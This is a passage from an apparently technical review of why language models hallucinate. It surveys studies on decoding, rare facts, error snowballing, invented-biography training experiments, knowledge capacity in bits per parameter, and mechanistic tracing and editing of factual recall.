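| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.9$ | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

All three rows use the same weights, so the decoding rule caused the differences. This supports Dziri's guess about sampling, though for a different task. Greedy decoding's advantage may come partly from repetition, because a text that keeps repeating one supported sentence introduces no new names to get wrong. Factual-nucleus sampling gets close to the greedy error rate with much less repetition, but its text is somewhat less varied than that of ordinary nucleus sampling.

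No decoding rule can supply a fact the model lacks. Under greedy decoding, the 530-billion-parameter model still credited *The Best of Me*, a Nicholas Sparks novel, to Gayle Forman. Forman writes similar books, and Lee and colleagues attribute such errors to associations between names that appear in similar contexts.

Continuing to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia left its error rate under nucleus sampling at 52.5%. Putting the article's title in front of every sentence, so that "he" or "she" had a clear referent, lowered the rate to 34.4%. It fell to 31.6% when the model also learned only from the second half of each sentence. Adding the titles may have taught the model to stay on topic as well as to get facts right, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

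### Rare facts

The singleton rate covers only the rarest facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured accuracy across a much wider range of frequencies. For each question in two trivia datasets, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" This requires access to the training text, so they relied mainly on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, two open model families whose developers had published it.

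The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. A fact in 10 documents is not a singleton, but the counts overstate how often the facts appeared, because only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Even so, models evidently need to see a fact several times, whereas the theorem's lower bound allows for a model that memorizes everything it sees once.

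This link between rarity and error is a correlation, and questions about rare facts might just be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this in two ways. Human annotators given the source text were most accurate on the rarest facts, so those questions were not harder to understand. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on the full text and once without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents, but made little difference on questions that had few, which both models answered poorly.

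The retraining experiment shows causation, because the researchers changed the training documents themselves. It shows that removing many documents removes knowledge, and it suggests, less directly, that adding documents about an obscure fact would teach the model that fact. The deletions also removed about 30% of the training text, so the retrained model was slightly worse overall.

Larger models do better on rare facts, but accuracy improves slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's results and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) parameters to do well on such facts. The estimate is based on one model family from 2022, and later models have changed in much more than size. Even so, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes persistent failures on infrequent facts despite better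 average performance.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the best measurement of this kind for Llama-2 in *Head-to-Tail*, using 18,171 questions they wrote about films, books, academics and general topics. They ranked entities by popularity and divided them into three groups, each accounting for a third of total popularity: a few very popular "head" entities, a middle "torso" and a long "tail", which includes over 99.9% of film titles. They prompted models to answer "unsure" when not confident. ChatGPT graded the answers and agreed with human graders 98% of the time.

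| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Wrong share of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama-2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama-2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |

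Both models answered fewer questions correctly about obscure entities, but only GPT-4 abstained much more often on them. Llama-2 abstained on just over half of the questions in every group, so wrong answers replaced the correct ones it lost. Fabrication here depended on how reliably a model abstained when it lacked the answer, as well as on how much it had learned.

The popularity figures come from votes, page views or the number of recorded facts, so they only approximate how often an entity appears in the training text. Obscure entities also differ from famous ones in other ways. For example, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk as the author of the 1996 book *Choke*, which is by Stuart Woods. Palahniuk wrote a better-known novel with the same title, so confusion between the two books may explain the error just as well as rarity does.

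Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found a similar pattern when they asked Llama 2-Chat 7B and ChatGPT to introduce 1,000 subjects of Wikipedia articles. Both models hallucinated least about the most frequently mentioned tenth. But all the subjects came from the 5,000 that Wikipedia mentions most, so even those mentioned less often were hardly obscure.

### Early errors that lead to later ones

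A model can also make a false claim that it can recognize as false. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. The number is prime, but GPT-4 answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The false explanation built on an answer that was already wrong, an effect the team calls snowballing.

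"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The questions in the first set were about whether a number is prime, those in the second about whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and those in the third about whether a list of flights connects two cities. A transformer probably can't solve large primality or route problems in the single step that produces its first word. Yet both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and then had to continue from that word.

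ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. These figures are a poor measure of general ability, because every question in a set has the same correct answer, so a model that leans even slightly towards the other answer can get many of them wrong. More interestingly, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims in its own explanations when shown them in isolation, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Llama 2-Chat 70B, which rejected 94%. These percentages may somewhat overstate the models' ability to recognise their errors, since a model that tends to answer "No" to short checks would reject false claims even if it didn't know they were false.

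The models made far fewer errors when asked to think step by step before answering. They answered every senator question correctly and made errors on at most 10% of the prime-number questions and 30% of the flight questions. When a model still failed, a false step in its reasoning usually led to further ones. Higher temperatures did not remove the effect, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the same for beam search, which tracks several candidate texts instead of one.

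Snowballing is close to the exposure bias that Dziri's group proposed for GPT-2, and *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a related mechanism, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the model's association with further false output. The evidence that committing to an answer early causes later false claims is still indirect, because reasoning first changes how much computation precedes the answer as well as which word comes first. A cleaner test would fix the first word, right or wrong, and count the false claims that follow. The models tested date from 2022 and 2023. Newer reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they avoid committing immediately but can still make a mistake in their reasoning.

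### Comparisons across training stages

*The Dawn After the Dark* also tries to find the stage of training at which fabrication arises. Li and colleagues built HaluEval 2.0, a test of 8,770 questions in biomedicine, finance, science, education and open-domain general knowledge. GPT-4 split each response into claims and judged them using only its own knowledge, so a hallucination here is a claim that GPT-4 labeled false. Its labels matched human labels more than 91% of the time in every domain.

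Llama 2-Chat 13B made at least one false claim in 79.2% of its open-domain responses and 39.1% of its science responses. On average, 30.4% of the claims in an open-domain response and 10.4% of those in a science response were false. Li and colleagues kept only questions on which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers, so these figures don't estimate how often the model makes false claims in ordinary use. They note this limitation, and *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark paper, repeats the warning.

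To examine the effect of pretraining data, the study compared three already trained models and concluded that scientific text greatly reduces hallucination in science. Galactica, trained largely on scientific text, made a false claim in 41.7% of its science responses, compared with 47.0% for GPT-NeoX, which was trained on more varied data. But Falcon, trained mostly on web pages, had the lowest rate, 36.8%. Falcon is also the largest of the three, with 40 billion parameters against 30 billion for Galactica and 20 billion for GPT-NeoX, and each developer cleaned its data differently.

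Measurements on finished models can establish correlation but not cause, because size, training text, cleaning and fine-tuning all change at once from one model to the next, and any of them could produce a difference in the fabrication rate. This also applies to *Head-to-Tail*, where the 33-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA answered 80.0% of questions wrongly and Llama-2 70B answered 34.0% wrongly. Sun and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning explain such differences, but their comparison can't confirm it.

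Testing one model at different stages of pretraining removes some of these alternatives. Li and colleagues tested 11 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Baichuan 2, saved after between 0.2 and 2.4 trillion tokens of pretraining. Its scores on general benchmarks rose, but its hallucination rate went up and down. Over the whole run, the rate fell in biomedicine, science and the open domain but rose in finance and education, so training on more text of the same kind evidently did not reliably reduce hallucination.

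They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA on different sets of 40,000 instructions. In biomedicine, the average share of false claims was 25.3% after training on real conversations with ChatGPT and 32.3% after training on conventional language tasks. In the open domain the gap was 3 points, too small to mean much with about 200 questions per domain. The base model was the same, so any real differences come from the instruction data. But the datasets differ in topic, style and length, and the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

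Response length complicates these measurements because a shorter response has fewer chances to contain an error. When Li and colleagues added example answers written by ChatGPT to the prompt, the share of Llama 2-Chat 7B's open-domain responses with at least one false claim fell from 77.4% to 53.8%. The average share of claims that were false changed little, from 33.2% to 30.3%, and in biomedicine it rose slightly. The examples probably made the model say less without much changing how often each claim was true.

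They report that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces hallucination more in some domains than in others, and that quantization, which compresses a model's weights to speed it up, increases hallucination. Their findings on decoding partly disagree with Lee's. Sampling for variety caused more hallucination than greedy decoding in professional domains, but less in open-ended ones.

Even in the comparisons within a single model, nobody knew exactly which facts were in the pretraining data of LLaMA or Baichuan 2, or how often they appeared. A wrong answer could therefore occur because the fact was missing from the data, because the model did not learn it from the data, or because the model learned it but failed to produce it.

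## Models trained from scratch on invented facts

By inventing the facts, researchers can tell whether a fact was missing from the training data or the model failed to learn or retrieve it. They make up people with random attributes, decide how often and in what wording each person appears, train a small model on those texts alone, and test what it recalls. The model cannot have learned the answers from web text, and researchers can check its answers against a complete list of the true facts. In these experiments, a fabrication is a false claim about the invented people.

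In *Physics of Language Models* (Part 3.1), Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created a set of 100,000 invented people that later studies reused. Each person has a unique name and a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a work city determined by the employer. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, comes from Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, each drawn from about 50 templates. Only the work city can be inferred from the other attributes, so the rest are arbitrary facts in the sense of the Kalai-Vempala bound.

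To test recall, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on the biographies of all the invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of them. They tested it with questions about the other half. The model had not been trained on any questions about these people, so its correct answers had to come from their biographies.

### Stored facts that questions fail to retrieve

The main model was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with random starting weights. After training on one fixed biography per person, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy when it saw the familiar text. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the population. A 682-million-parameter model that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed. More varied text made the difference:

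| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, with different wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read attributes from the model's internal activations. In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to the combination of preceding facts, such as the birthday and university, rather than to the person. A question gives only the name, so the model doesn't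 retrieve the employer. In the model trained on five varied, shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

A model can therefore give a false answer about a fact that its weights contain. The fine-tuning examples never included "I don't know", so most of the answers marked wrong were presumably wrong names and dates, though the strict scoring also rejected nearly correct answers. Tests with the Llama architecture gave similar results.

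Two other changes helped without rewriting the biographies of the people being tested. Mixing the questions into training from the start raised accuracy to 86.6%, but questions then made up four-fifths of the training entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining. Adding 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, raised accuracy on the people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and then done the same for everyone else.

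### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* (Part 3.3), measured how much a model can store. They counted knowledge in bits. Picking one city out of 200 takes $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits, and one person's attributes come to 47.6 bits without the name. For a model with $P$ parameters trained on $N$ people, they defined

$$\text{capacity ratio} = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

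Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average losses per person on names and attributes. If the model predicts every attribute with certainty, $p_2$ is zero and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. If it guesses uniformly, $e^{p_2}$ equals $S_0$ and the attributes contribute nothing. Partial knowledge contributes an amount in between. For example, narrowing a birth city from 200 options to two contributes 6.6 bits.

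In one study, researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in any wording, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Because the biographies varied in wording and order, fine-tuned models could use most of this knowledge to answer questions.

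At those rates, a 124-million-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model could hold the following (names not counted):

| | 124 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 exposures, 2 bits per parameter | 248 million bits, or 5.2 million people | 14 billion bits, or 294 million people |
| 100 exposures, 1 bit per parameter | 124 million bits, or 2.6 million people | 7 billion bits, or 147 million people |

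The figures in the first column are somewhat high. The biographies use only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the parameters for the rest and count the smallest GPT-2 as an 88-million-parameter model. Using that count would lower the figure of 5.2 million people to 3.7 million. The second column is an extrapolation to a model 14 times larger than any in the main experiments.

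These capacities are small compared with the real training sets, though large compared with a list of birthdays. A capacity of 248 million bits spread over GPT-2's 8 million web pages is 31 bits per page, less than one invented person's attributes. Llama-2 7B has one bit of capacity for every 143 of its 2 trillion training tokens, whereas an invented biography contains 47.6 bits in about 73 tokens.

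Allen-Zhu and Li nevertheless estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They did not measure this amount, which works out to less than 0.7 bits per word across 20.5 billion words. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a database of structured facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

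The figure of 2 bits also depends on the task. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different transformer that had to memorize random labels. The evidence that capacity grows roughly linearly with model size is stronger than the evidence for any one constant.

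In the biography experiments, compressing (quantizing) the trained weights to 8 bits each removed almost no knowledge, but compressing them to 4 bits removed more than half of it. This loss may partly explain why Li and colleagues found more hallucination in quantized models.

### GPT-2 and Llama architectures on the same facts

To isolate the effect of architecture, Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 and Llama models of comparable sizes from scratch on the same biographies. After 1,000 exposures to each biography, both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Llama stored slightly less only in models below 10 million parameters, and using the same word table for input and output, as GPT-2 does, removed most of that difference.

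With 100 exposures per fact, Llama's capacity was up to 1.3 times lower than GPT-2's, even in larger models. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Allen-Zhu and Li reported the best of three learning rates for Llama and mostly used a single preset rate for GPT-2. They then replaced Llama's components with GPT-2's one at a time. In all but tiny models, the gap came from the gated feed-forward layer (the part of each transformer layer that processes each position separately), and replacing it with GPT-2's plain version restored the capacity. The gated version trains less stably and learns more slowly, so it falls behind on facts that appear moderately often but catches up on common ones.

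Allen-Zhu and Li equate a factor of 1.3 with a drop in accuracy from about 90% to 70% in one case. But their "GPT-2" is a modernized version that uses rotary position embeddings, as Llama does, and leaves out dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of one component and does not rank the released models. Even the smallest Llama-2 has more than four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, which would easily outweigh a factor of 1.3.

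### Spare capacity and confident errors about unseen people

A model cannot store a fact that its training text lacks, whatever its capacity. Extra capacity might still prevent fabrication if the model used it to distinguish people who appeared in training from those who did not, but ordinary next-token training does little to encourage this, because the biographies give a definite city for every name.

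Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed recall throughout training. Their main model had 44 million parameters and learned about 64,000 invented people. They tested it on sentence templates that it had not seen used for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a sentence. Learning had three phases:

- The model quickly learned the overall distribution of each attribute, such as which cities occur as birthplaces.
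- Its performance then stalled at the level of an ideal guesser who knows that distribution but nothing about individuals. The plateau lasted longer with more people, almost in proportion to their number.
- Finally, it began to connect individual names with their attributes.

During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. To check that this was the bottleneck, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

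Showing some people more often than others also shortened it, which may partly explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrities helped. With 128,000 people and a fixed training budget, starting on a subset and then adding everyone else gave 94.9% accuracy. Using the whole budget on 83,000 people gave 97.7% accuracy on those people, or only 63.3% across all 128,000.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. If there were 800 equally common birthplaces, the best prediction for an unfamiliar person would give each city a probability of 1/800, for a loss of $\ln 800 = 6.7$. Putting 50% on one wrong city and spreading the rest evenly would give the right city about 1/1,600 and raise the loss to 7.4. A loss above that of the best prediction therefore indicates unjustified confidence. The loss on unseen people rose above that level shortly after the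 plateau, just as the model began to learn about the people in its training text.

The model's confidence in its answers changed at that point, but a model still on the plateau would also name a wrong city nearly every time if someone sampled its answer.

The model had far more capacity than it needed. By the same calculation as before, each person in this population carries about 59 bits, so all 64,000 need about 3.8 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 88 million bits. It also needed far fewer than 1,000 exposures, since each person appeared only about 32 times. The higher counts in Allen-Zhu and Li's work are needed to fill a model to capacity, and a model with capacity left over can learn from fewer. Although the model learned the seen people easily, it still made confident errors about the unseen ones.

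The model was still less confident about unseen people than about seen ones, so its probabilities are of some use for detecting fabrications. Zucchet and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, and most of their experiments used a single training run per setting. The results hardly changed when they enlarged the population gradually during training, even though a model that keeps encountering new names, as one trained on the web does, could learn to be less confident about them.

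A model can learn to abstain on unfamiliar subjects if its training favours that. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on synthetic text based on a selected set of Wikipedia articles. The model abstained on 67% of 600 subjects outside that set, compared with 20% of subjects inside it. OLMoE, an open model trained in a more usual way, abstained on only 7% of the outside subjects. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause, and abstaining on a fifth of the familiar subjects is a drawback.

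### A test of the singleton bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the Kalai-Vempala bound by varying the singleton rate directly. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were real film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They gave each record a random number of copies and sampled 10,000 records for training. By changing the distribution of copies, they could move the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any record not in the list of true ones counted as fabricated.

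The fabrication rate rose almost linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. This matches the predicted direction but does not strictly test the inequality. With a singleton rate near 100%, a fabrication rate of 50% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 50% (ignoring the small correction terms). Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but Miao and Kearns say they used the bound as a guide and did not check it exactly.

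The same trend could have other explanations. A higher singleton rate also means more distinct facts with fewer copies of each, which would hurt any learner that benefits from repetition. Bigram models are too weak for the task, since they choose a film's year from its genre alone. Miao and Kearns found that models with longer contexts fabricated less, so some of the errors came from poor fit rather than singletons.

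They also tried to reduce fabrication by making calibration worse on purpose. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training records halved the bigram models' fabrication rate in some cases. They then moved to transformers, which they did not train from scratch. They fine-tuned released versions of GPT-2 and of T5, a Google model that reads its whole input before it writes, on 10,000 invented biographies. Lower singleton rates again went with less fabrication. Repeating a small share of the examples had opposite effects in the two families:

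| Models | Repetition early in fine-tuning | Repetition late in fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Small and T5-Large | little or no change in fabrication | less fabrication |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | 8–10% less fabrication | more fabrication |

The reduction of up to 40% reported in the paper's abstract comes from T5-Small with late repetition. Applying the same method to GPT-2 would increase fabrication. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two architectures' different attention patterns explain the opposite effects, but they did not test this.

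Miscalibration also may not have caused the improvement in T5. In the main example, the singleton rate was 27.65%, and Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times. If those copies count as training data, the singleton rate in that stage falls by about a third, to about 18%. The repetition thus lowers the singleton rate and raises miscalibration, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may generate the repeated facts more often, which would lower the share of false statements without teaching the model anything new about the other facts.

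### From invented biographies to web text

Some of the artificiality of the biographies matters little. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama rewrite them in a more natural style, with invented career details, and the main results on extraction held. Adding celebrities to this version raised accuracy on the other people from 10.0% to 76.3%. The models used some of their storage capacity for the irrelevant details, which left only slightly less for the facts.

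The storage experiments' range of 100 to 1,000 exposures is also plausible, since it is close to how often a sample of real entities appears in the Pile, a public training corpus. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports median counts for these entities from 112 to 1,989 across different kinds of fact. But Kandpal and colleagues found that a text can mention an entity without stating the fact in question, so many real facts get far fewer useful exposures than the name counts suggest.

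The mixture of texts makes a bigger difference. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven-eighths of the training tokens from biographies of 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or not at all in the smaller runs. The model still saw each person in the remaining eighth 100 times, but it stored as much as 20 times less about them. Extending training to 300 exposures reduced the loss to a factor of three. Filler about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did not reduce what the model stored about the others. A large supply of one-off facts is thus hard to learn and can also slow the learning of other facts. Marking the useful texts with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, cut the 20-fold loss to a factor of two.

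The web contains both kinds of filler and much that falls between them, so the 2-bit figure is better read as what a model can store under favourable conditions than as an estimate for Llama-2. The celebrity effect disappeared when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books. The model's English improved, but it still could not answer questions about the other people. Varied text seems to help with other facts only when it has a similar form.

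Real facts also depend on one another. Surnames correlate with birthplaces, and employers with fields of study, so a model can guess better about real strangers than about invented ones. Web pages also contradict each other, whereas every invented biography agrees with the master list. The invented populations are therefore good evidence about mechanisms, namely that a model can store a fact but fail to recall it when asked, and that a model with spare capacity can answer confidently about names it has never seen. They are poor evidence about how often either happens in a released model, because that depends on the frequency, wording and consistency of facts in text the experimenters did not write.

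## Tracing factual recall and error inside the models

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies showed that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Researchers look for such failures in GPT-2 and Llama-2 by studying the models' activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. In these studies, hallucination means a false statement about the world. In probing, researchers train a classifier to read something from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In an intervention, researchers change some activations and measure how the output changes. This shows that those activations affect the output, although a large change can push the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

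### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the point at which GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, recalls a fact. At each of the model's 48 layers, every token of the prompt has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to this state, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) adds the result of processing that token on its own.

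Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers save every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for the subject, the Space Needle. The noise is three times as large as the normal variation between tokens, so the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
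3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there. If the probability recovers, that state carried information the answer depended on.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of which states matter. Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run.

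| What they restored | Position and layer | Average recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden state | last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs from ten adjacent layers | last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs from ten adjacent layers | last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs from ten adjacent layers | last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 points |

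Restoring one hidden state out of hundreds thus recovers almost half of the loss. The new finding was the strong effect of middle-layer states at the subject's last token. An effect at the end of the prompt was expected, because the model makes its prediction there. Restoring a single layer's MLP output did almost nothing, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers.

Meng and colleagues also repeated the restoration with the MLPs at the subject token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a low layer then no longer helped, but restoring a higher one still did. Freezing attention had no such effect. They concluded that the middle MLPs take in the subject's name and add stored properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

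Some individual cases differ from the averages. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. In one low-confidence case, no MLP output at the name had much effect, and the model seems to have predicted that a musician played the piano from the word "performing". Smaller GPT-2 models, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar maps, though early attention played a larger role in the latter two. These results all concern facts the models predicted correctly, so they show where recall happens but provide little direct evidence about errors.

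### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how the same GPT-2 and GPT-J get from the subject to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and again kept only those that the model completed correctly.

The main intervention stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in several adjacent layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35 to 45% at earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the information about the subject does.

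Geva and colleagues examined the subject's hidden state with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step early to turn a hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper-middle layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

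The model still has to select one attribute out of many. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token had the right answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. Just before attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting it and not just copying the top entry. In 30.2% of the extractions, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject to the answer, so MLPs are not the only place where facts are stored.

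In this two-step account, early MLPs gather attributes at the subject (enrichment), and later attention picks one of them (extraction). The account fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results well. In their model trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could not read the employer from the model's hidden states at the person's name, so enrichment there had not provided an employer for later attention to extract. The logit lens is approximate, especially in early layers, but the blocking experiments do not depend on it.

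### Editing facts and the dispute over location

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts in the weights. They treated the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that maps a key vector, which identifies the subject, to a value vector, which holds its properties. Their method, ROME, computes the key $k_*$ from texts that mention the subject, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and then updates one layer:

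$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common and keeps changes to other stored facts small.

On 7,500 deliberately false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one 100.0% of the time, and 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should stay the same, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits at layer 18, close to the site found by causal tracing, carried over best to reworded prompts.

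Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. A successful edit does not show that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the edit had to be made in that place, or that no other place would work better. Geva and colleagues report that Hase's group could change facts by editing weights outside the places where localization methods suggest the facts are stored. An edit anywhere along the route from subject to answer may override a fact without changing the place where it is stored.

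Meng's hypothesis partly answers this objection, because it already proposed that any middle MLP could store a given fact equally well, so edits at several middle layers should succeed. Success outside that range is harder to explain. This discrepancy prompted Geva and colleagues' study, and an edit could take effect at several of the steps they found. Researchers still use tracing to shortlist layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced it on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10, but it also compared eight candidate groups of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each. Combining the two is sensible, because causal tracing is good evidence that a hidden state mattered to an answer but poor evidence about which weights to change.

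Editing also does little to reduce fabrication in general. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims that are likely to be false.

### Two recall failures in Llama-2

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, applied the two-step account to wrong answers. They tested an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the similarly sized Pythia, and GPT-J on a pool of about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions. For each error, they used the logit lens to find how highly the right answer ranked in the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2), they classed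 the error as an extraction failure, because the model had apparently retrieved the answer but failed to select it. They classed the rest as enrichment failures, meaning the lower layers had supplied too little knowledge about the subject.

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from weak enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
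| Errors from failed extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

An intervention supported the division. Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject until the model favored the right answer, then put back one activation at a time from the original, wrong run. For enrichment failures, the activations that did most to bring the error back came from lower MLPs at the subject. For extraction failures, they came from upper attention layers just before the answer. (The paper's written cut-off for "favored" is loose, since it admits cases where the wrong answer is still up to 2.7 times as likely as the right one.)

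In extraction failures, the subject's input vector was more closely associated with the wrong answer than with the right one (1.69 against 1.17). In enrichment failures, both associations were weaker. Adding noise to the subject corrected extraction failures about 55% of the time, but enrichment failures only 14% of the time. Yu and colleagues' table shows higher entropy, meaning less certainty, for extraction failures (4.76) than for enrichment failures (4.54), although their text says the models were less certain when enrichment failed.

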